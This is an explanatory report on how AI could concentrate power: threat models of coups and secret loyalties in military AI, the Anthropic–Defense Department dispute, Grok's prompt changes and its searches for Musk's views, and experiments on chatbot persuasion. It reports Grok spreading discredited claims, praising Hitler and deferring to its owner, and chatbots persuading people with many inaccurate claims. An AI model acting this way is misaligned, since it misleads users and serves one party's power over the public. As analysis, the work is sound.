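Courts might be too slow or too timid to stop a takeover. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the government with AI systems loyal to him and pressures judges into allowing it. Hadshar argues more generally that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. A court can declare a dismissal or a merger unlawful, but the ruling has no effect if the officials who should carry it out are AI systems loyal to the defendant.

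AI could also spread power. If competition stays strong, ordinary people will get better and better AI, which might help large numbers of voters work out what they want and act together. Hadshar thinks the majority could become more powerful than in the past. But tools that help voters coordinate would help plotters too. She also expects AI to make it much easier to turn money into labour. Today a billionaire has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, he could buy more computing power and run more copies of an AI system.

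The technology is the most speculative part of both stories. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving. Some important abilities may stay limited even if AI keeps improving. Persuasion might be one, if people are already fairly good at resisting it. Forethought argues that preparation has to start before anyone knows how far these abilities will go, because they could arrive quickly and good rules are difficult to write. That argument is stronger for precautions that are easy to adopt or useful anyway, such as protecting whistleblowers, than for burdensome ones.

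### Proposed safeguards

A leader determined to take power could remove some safeguards. Forethought still thinks safeguards are worthwhile, because many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if they happened to have the means.

One of its proposals is that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Armies could keep their existing chain of command and put small groups of autonomous weapons under different officers. Alternatively, using a large group of weapons could require approval from several people, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought suggests more tentatively that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

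It also recommends that armed forces buy from several suppliers. These suppliers need to design their products with AI from different companies, because a secret loyalty in one shared AI could spread to every weapon. Independent auditors should check models for secret loyalties, although a study published in May 2026 found that detection rates were still low.

Forethought wants AI companies to have several people review all the code used to develop a model, and to give employees and auditors access to the most powerful AI research tools. These measures could slow development, so a company in a close race has a reason to skip them.

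Some safeguards may only shift the danger from one actor to another. Government oversight makes a coup by a company harder, but it also gives officials more control over AI, which they could abuse. Hadshar describes a well-meaning company that hides a loyalty in its AI systems so that it can deactivate them if the government tries to use them to seize power. An effective audit would remove that protection along with the dangerous loyalties.

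Developers have begun to write rules for their models that address seizures of power. In 2025 Forethought observed that existing rules were not designed with coups in mind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, partly responds to this kind of danger. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even at Anthropic's request. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec in force at the start of 2026 is less specific, but it rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models. The company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and an army is more likely than most customers to want a specialised model.

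Forethought also hoped that contracts between AI companies and governments could serve as a safeguard. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, so a limit in a contract should be hard for one leader to remove. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this idea.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

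According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

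Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Department held that the president and the military decide how the country fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were understandable but that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

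Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. A day later Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating for the Department, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

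The company challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The law in her case covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no basis for thinking Anthropic would. The Department had warned of backdoors, but Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military deployed it. Lin also stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

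In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued against Lin's decision. He accepted that courts may review claims of national security and that a company may criticise the government. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses.

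A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this second law does not require bad intent. It was enough that Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

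The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin's order gives a less alarming account of what appear to be the same events. According to the order, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use in question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

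The timing may have mattered too. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Its judges were reluctant to override the Department during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Forethought had warned that AI would face less scrutiny in a crisis. Here the conflict made judges more willing to defer to the government, although they were ruling on which supplier it could exclude, not on whether it could use AI for surveillance.

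Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that companies cannot promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to a designation. On November 18, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Department did not wait for the courts to begin moving away from Anthropic's technology, and MeriTalk reports that Michael said in June the move was about two-thirds complete.

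The dispute shows how little one supplier's terms can achieve, though it is not evidence that anyone was planning to seize power. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see how the Department used Claude. The Department could also turn to competitors that set fewer limits. Forethought wants armed forces to have several suppliers so that no single company can betray them, but this also lets a government avoid the supplier with the strictest rules. Contractual limits would hold better if every supplier insisted on the same ones.

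Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations. That is a serious complaint for anyone worried about unaccountable companies, even though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. The Department's fear of a model with hidden biases also resembles Forethought's worry about secret loyalties. But a promise to stay within the law protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the executive branch usually makes the first judgement about what the law allows. If Congress banned the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit, the ban would apply to every supplier and come from people whom voters can remove.

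## X and Grok: one owner, a news feed and a chatbot

Technology companies influence what the public reads, and Elon Musk has an unusual amount of that influence. He controls the social network X, the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on X, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Researchers have tested all three for political slant. Their results are relevant to what Hadshar calls the epistemic route to power, but they are not evidence that anyone is trying to take over a state.

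### Who controls them

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. His AI company, xAI, makes Grok. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now owns both X and Grok, according to Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026). The AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

SpaceX has been publicly traded since June 2026, but outside shareholders cannot outvote Musk. He holds about 85% of the votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* puts his share of the votes at about 82% and his share of the equity at about 42%. The first is larger because some of his shares carry ten votes each and because SpaceX lets him vote with shares he has not yet earned. He has much firmer control of SpaceX than Anthropic's founders will together have of Anthropic.

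In October, Musk disclosed that the boards of SpaceX and Tesla had set up committees to examine a merger. They have not agreed on terms. Barclays analysts estimate that he might own 37% of the combined company and hold 56% of its votes, which would give him less control than he has over SpaceX now.

These figures show who could decide what X and Grok do, but not who made any particular decision. Who decided on some of the changes to Grok is still in dispute.

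### The feed experiment

X has two feeds. "Following" shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. "For you", the default, uses a feed algorithm to choose and order posts, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compared the two feeds in a randomised experiment.

The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, without help from X. They assigned each person at random to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the surveys at the beginning and the end.

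About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. This let the researchers measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off, among the other 3,759. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those in the same group who kept their old feed.

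| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
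| Followed at least one political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except following activists, where the result was borderline. For example, about 25% of the people who switched it on thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the outcomes.

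The effect sizes are uncertain, and the effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. The overall finding is more certain than any single figure, because an index combining all the questions on policy and current events also moved to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations.

Participants' party loyalty did not change measurably. They did not become more likely to identify as Republicans or come to dislike the other party more. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), party identity may take much longer to change than opinions about current issues. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

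### Why the effect did not reverse

The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations accounted for about 27% of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the algorithmic ones. The share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm gave conservative posts the bigger boost, though liberal posts were still almost twice as common. It also favoured popular posts. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as in the chronological one.

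Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people keep following accounts they discover through the algorithm. For example, a woman who follows her local newspaper and a football club might see an activist's post about immigration in the algorithmic feed, like it, and follow him. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts.

The data fit this explanation. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. In these users' chronological feeds, which don't use the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched it on.

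Another possibility is that the two groups differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had deliberately rejected the default, and they were somewhat older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. A stronger desire for control, for example, might affect both the choice of feed and the response to new content.

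The finding that switching off X's algorithm had no effect also helps explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. The Meta study only tested switching an algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on attitudes in the X experiment either, so it doesn't show that feed algorithms have little political influence, as it had seemed to. By 2020 the users may already have been following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

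Studies in which people gave up Facebook altogether are consistent with this. Leaving the platform also removes the accounts people have chosen to follow, and in 2018 it reduced political polarisation. Meta's algorithms may still have less political effect than X's, since the platforms have different content and owners. To find out, researchers would need to test what happens when people on other platforms switch an algorithm on.

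### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended to move users to the right. Musk owned the platform at the time, but he did not publicly endorse Trump until a year later. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, offers an innocent explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The algorithm promotes the posts that best hold people's attention, and in the United States in 2023 these happened to be conservative. In another country the same algorithm might favour the left. This is plausible, but an owner who knows about such a side effect and leaves it alone has still chosen to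 allow it.

The experiment also does not measure today's algorithm. X can change the software at any time, and could have done so during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing. The participants were active users, so the effect on people who rarely open X is probably smaller.

About 21% of American adults say they use X, according to a Pew figure that Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo cites in the same collection of comments. She adds that journalists and politicians have a strong presence on X and carry what they read there into other media. X might therefore influence people who have never used it, but the experiment did not measure that.

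### Grok's instructions in 2025

More direct evidence of what xAI wanted from Grok comes from its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. xAI publishes Grok's prompt, and in 2025 this revealed several embarrassing changes.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee at xAI, who he said had made it without asking anyone. He said that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He also argued that the episode showed the value of keeping the prompts open, which is fair, since outsiders caught the problem.

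In May, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim that white people there are victims of an organised extermination. Grok repeated the claim in public. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the employee acted unilaterally, and xAI quickly disabled the instruction.

In June, a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI changed Grok's instructions, this time as company policy. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward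 tilt*, noted that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the new wording.

Soon afterwards Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, but restored a version of it on July 15.

That same month, users discovered that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). It did the same for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. In a test by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily, Grok did not mention Musk in most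 answers.

The system prompt contained no instruction to do this, and it included one to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, because xAI had made it, searched for what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. xAI said a truth-seeking AI should not behave this way. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

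xAI gave a similar explanation for a second fault in Grok 4. Asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found jokes about "MechaHitler". The company told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

According to xAI, nobody had built in Grok's searches for Musk's views, so they were not evidence of a secret loyalty, though they had a similar effect on a few questions. They also show the limits of publishing a system prompt, because a careful reader of the prompt would have found only a request for balance. Users discovered the searches because Grok displayed them as it worked. A model that deferred to its owner without searching for his posts would be much harder to detect.

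### The Times test

The New York Times tried to measure how far the changes had moved Grok's politics. Its reporters recreated earlier versions of the chatbot with the system prompts xAI had used over time, then asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on the government and the economy, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). Its answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Times took this as a sign that Musk might not be able to change Grok's behaviour at will.

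Some of Grok's answers changed completely. Under the May 16 prompt, it would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it said it lacked neutral statistics. After the July changes, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts another case, in which a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would fix it by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

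Musk holds that Grok's earlier answers were the biased ones, and has called it too "woke". xAI describes it as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". An answer that moves to the right could be more accurate. But the Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This weakens the case that the public version needed correcting, and suggests that most of the slant came from a few sentences in the prompt, not from the model's training.

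The test used only 41 questions, and Grok's answers to survey questions are just a rough guide to what it tells someone in a long conversation. The test also did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind, which other researchers have studied with other chatbots.

### An encyclopedia written by Grok

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 it had more than six million. Musk has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". He explained in September 2025 that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page and work out what was true, partly true, false or missing. It would then "remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context", as Fortune (2025) quotes him.

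In an early review of Grokipedia, PolitiFact found that where the articles it reviewed differed from Wikipedia's, the material Grok added lacked references, cited sources that did not support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament tended to rely on lower-quality sources than Wikipedia's did. They also had the impression that Grokipedia gave more prominence to controversies, but did not test this across the whole site.

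A larger audit, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026), compared 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. It took the politics of each person's party from an existing set of expert ratings. Four AI models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

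The judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, against about 30% of the Wikipedia ones. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although Grok's scores for the two were close. On both sites, the bias was more often in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to those with liberal views on gay rights. Wikipedia's leaned slightly the other way on social issues. Politicians' ideology explained about 22% of the variation in the ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia.

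Using AI models to judge political bias is risky because they have biases too. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. All four models gave an article exactly the same rating less than a quarter of the time, though they seldom disagreed about the direction of a bias. Nobody has compared their ratings with those of human readers. The definition of neutrality also came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, about 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

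*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, November 2026) used a different method and reached a conclusion more favorable to Musk. The study used software that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals, and applied it to the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia article seemed to have a more conservative author than the Wikipedia one. This was true for only about half of the Democrats.

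Koch and Posztos compared the articles with how members of Congress had voted. On Grokipedia, the article author's apparent politics followed the politician's own about twice as closely as on Wikipedia. Very conservative politicians got more conservative biographies, and very liberal ones got more liberal ones. Koch and Posztos therefore think party favouritism is the wrong explanation. Grok may instead be describing each politician as a supporter would. For example, Grokipedia introduces Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia states in a neutral tone that he signed an abortion law.

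They also looked for signs that Grokipedia had helped politicians whom Musk supported financially. The shift was not significantly greater for Republicans in races where his super PAC had spent at least $100,000 than for other Republicans in contested races. The first group had only 27 people, so the test could have missed a small difference but not a very large one. The software also cannot reliably distinguish taking a side from describing somebody else's views.

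People play little part in correcting Grokipedia. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them and also makes its own suggestions. By early 2026, Grok had made more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to a Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis described in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and a slightly higher share, 70%, of those from people. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". The Tow Center's analysis does not show how much Musk affects Grok's decisions.

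DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any Grokipedia article had changed after April 24. Thousands of suggested edits were unanswered, and the public log wrongly listed many accepted edits as rejected. xAI gave no explanation. Grok was processing edits again by late September, according to Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*.

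Grokipedia is still much less influential than Wikipedia, but people can read its claims without visiting the site because other AI systems cite it. DiResta and Robertson point to a March 2026 count of about 356,000 Grokipedia citations in those systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

### Is Musk like a newspaper owner?

Newspaper owners have long chosen editors who share their politics, and few people in a democracy think the government should stop them. Musk could reasonably claim the same freedom. His opinions are well known, and anyone who dislikes Grok can use a competitor. xAI has also published instructions for Grok of a kind that a newspaper would normally keep internal. A government that could decide Grok's answers were too conservative would have a power over public debate at least as worrying as Musk's.

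The comparison is weaker in other respects. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so rivals and critics can see what it prints and object. A feed is different for each user, and a chatbot answers in private. Detecting the political effect of X's feed took a seven-week experiment with thousands of people. Readers also know that a newspaper has a point of view, but they may take an answer from a chatbot or an encyclopedia as fact. Many Grokipedia articles carry the words "Fact-checked by Grok".

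A newspaper owner also depends on other people. If he wants a new line on immigration, editors have to agree and reporters have to write the stories. Some may argue, leak the order or resign. With a chatbot, one new sentence in the system prompt can change millions of answers overnight. Stead and Hobbs's point about generals and officials applies here on a smaller scale, because the people who might have refused are no longer needed. If xAI's accounts of February and May are accurate, even an ordinary employee could change the prompt without asking anyone.

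Musk's control over Grok has been clumsy. A third of the answers in the Times test moved in the opposite direction to the one he wanted, and one attempt to make Grok less politically correct led it to praise Hitler. Grok has also criticised Musk to users. Better techniques for controlling AI systems would make them safer in many ways, but would also remove this accidental protection against an owner who wants to shape opinion.

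The newspaper analogy therefore works best for choices that an owner makes openly. A chatbot that announced its conservative or socialist outlook would be much like a partisan newspaper. An undisclosed instruction to ignore criticism of the owner is harder to defend by this analogy, because readers can't allow for a bias they don't know about. xAI's published prompts are a partial safeguard, since they don't show how the company trained the model. When Grok 4 came out, xAI had not released the kind of technical report on training and testing that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish.

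None of this amounts to power concentration. People can leave X, and most Americans don't use it. The measured effects were a few percentage points on particular issues. Effects of that size could matter in a close election, and Musk also spends heavily on elections, but voters and rival media can still oppose him.

### Other companies' models

Every developer shapes its model's politics, because it has to decide which texts the model learns from, which answers training rewards, and what the model should do when people disagree. A company that never thinks about politics still makes these decisions, and its model may lean one way without anyone intending it.

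In explaining their choice of judges, Vlahos and colleagues report that studies have repeatedly found most of the leading models to lean somewhat left of centre. They describe Anthropic's Claude as typical, even though Anthropic has explicitly trained it to be politically even-handed. DeepSeek's model also leans left on economic and social questions, but it stands out from Western models on geopolitics and is very restrictive about what it will discuss. Mistral's is centrist by default but has biases about particular political parties and figures. One study put Grok with the left-leaning majority, but another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

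Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left therefore has some support, whatever one thinks of his remedy. His critics can reply that a tendency shared by many companies' chatbots is different from an owner publicly objecting to an answer and getting a new one soon afterwards. But the shared tendency could have the larger effect, because people can't escape it by switching to a competitor and it can arise without anyone intending it.

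## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can change political opinions by having them argue for a policy or a candidate and asking people for their views before and after. These experiments help show whether someone with enough money could use AI to change people's opinions. One conversation can move people by several points, although most of the change fades within months. Running the AI costs a few cents per conversation, but getting a stranger to talk to it costs dollars.

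### How to measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot can win support for a higher minimum wage. Each participant first rates the policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which might chat about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards, everyone rates the policy again. If average support ends at 58 in the chatbot group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 points.

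Without random assignment, the researchers might only learn that people who like discussing politics with chatbots differ from people who don't. The control group lets them separate the chatbot's effect from anything else that could change the ratings, such as a news story that day. A follow-up survey weeks or months later measures how much of the effect lasts.

An effect of 8 points is an average, so everyone might have moved a little, or a few people might have moved a long way. It doesn't mean that 8 people in 100 changed sides, because someone whose support rises from 70 to 78 would probably have voted the same way without the conversation.

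### Voters in three countries

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Its instructions were to be polite and factual, and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Support for its candidate rose by around 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that effect remained a month later. The conversations raised support more among the candidate's opponents than among existing supporters.

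The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants respectively, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that roughly one in ten respondents in those countries reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than 10 points. Americans had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

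Lin's team checked thousands of the chatbots' claims and found that most were accurate. But chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and AI models. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, so instructing them to be truthful does not make them equally accurate when arguing for either side.

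### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines which features make chatbots persuasive. The preprint reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 British participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Combining the most effective features would move it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

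Talking with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a usable product, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although both were the same scale. By the study's estimates, a hundredfold increase in computing power would have added slightly less than that.

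Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models. It raised a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which already had extensive post-training, gained only about 0.6 points.

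The simplest way to make the chatbots more persuasive was to change the prompt. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that political campaigners favour did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and swaps personal stories. Giving the chatbot information about the user added less than a point, which suggests that AI will not persuade mainly by exploiting personal data.

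With the successful methods, the chatbot made more claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between set-ups.

### Persuasion and truth

About 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, nearly twice the average rate.

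The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy is probably a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. An honest campaigner could therefore check the chatbot's facts without losing much persuasive power, but one who cared only about results would have little reason to do so.

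Audiences are unlikely to notice when a persuader makes false claims. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Those later experiments compared AI with unusually persuasive people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people in Britain, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the ten policy issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

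The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, but the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

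The AI's lead came mostly from writing faster and at greater length, which let it supply more material. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. There was no sign that the AI was better at choosing words.

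Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better than the debaters. They moved political opinions by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI did. The researchers then let the canvassers raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had collected over £800,000. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to Anthropic's Claude raised it by about 21p.

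The persuaders in these experiments communicated only by text, and the humans were not allowed to paste in prepared material. Canvassers might be more persuasive face to face, and a friend's opinion may have more influence than any stranger's. But text is a common medium for politics, and US campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle.

An earlier comparison found no advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos of people in two experiments with over 10,000 participants. In the first, the chatbot and a teacher's three-minute video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points. In the second, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The models were older,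 and their instructions stressed listening and building rapport, much like the deep canvassing that did poorly in the British experiments. The chatbots might have been more persuasive than the videos if they had been given a fact-heavy prompt.

### Who can get the most persuasive AI

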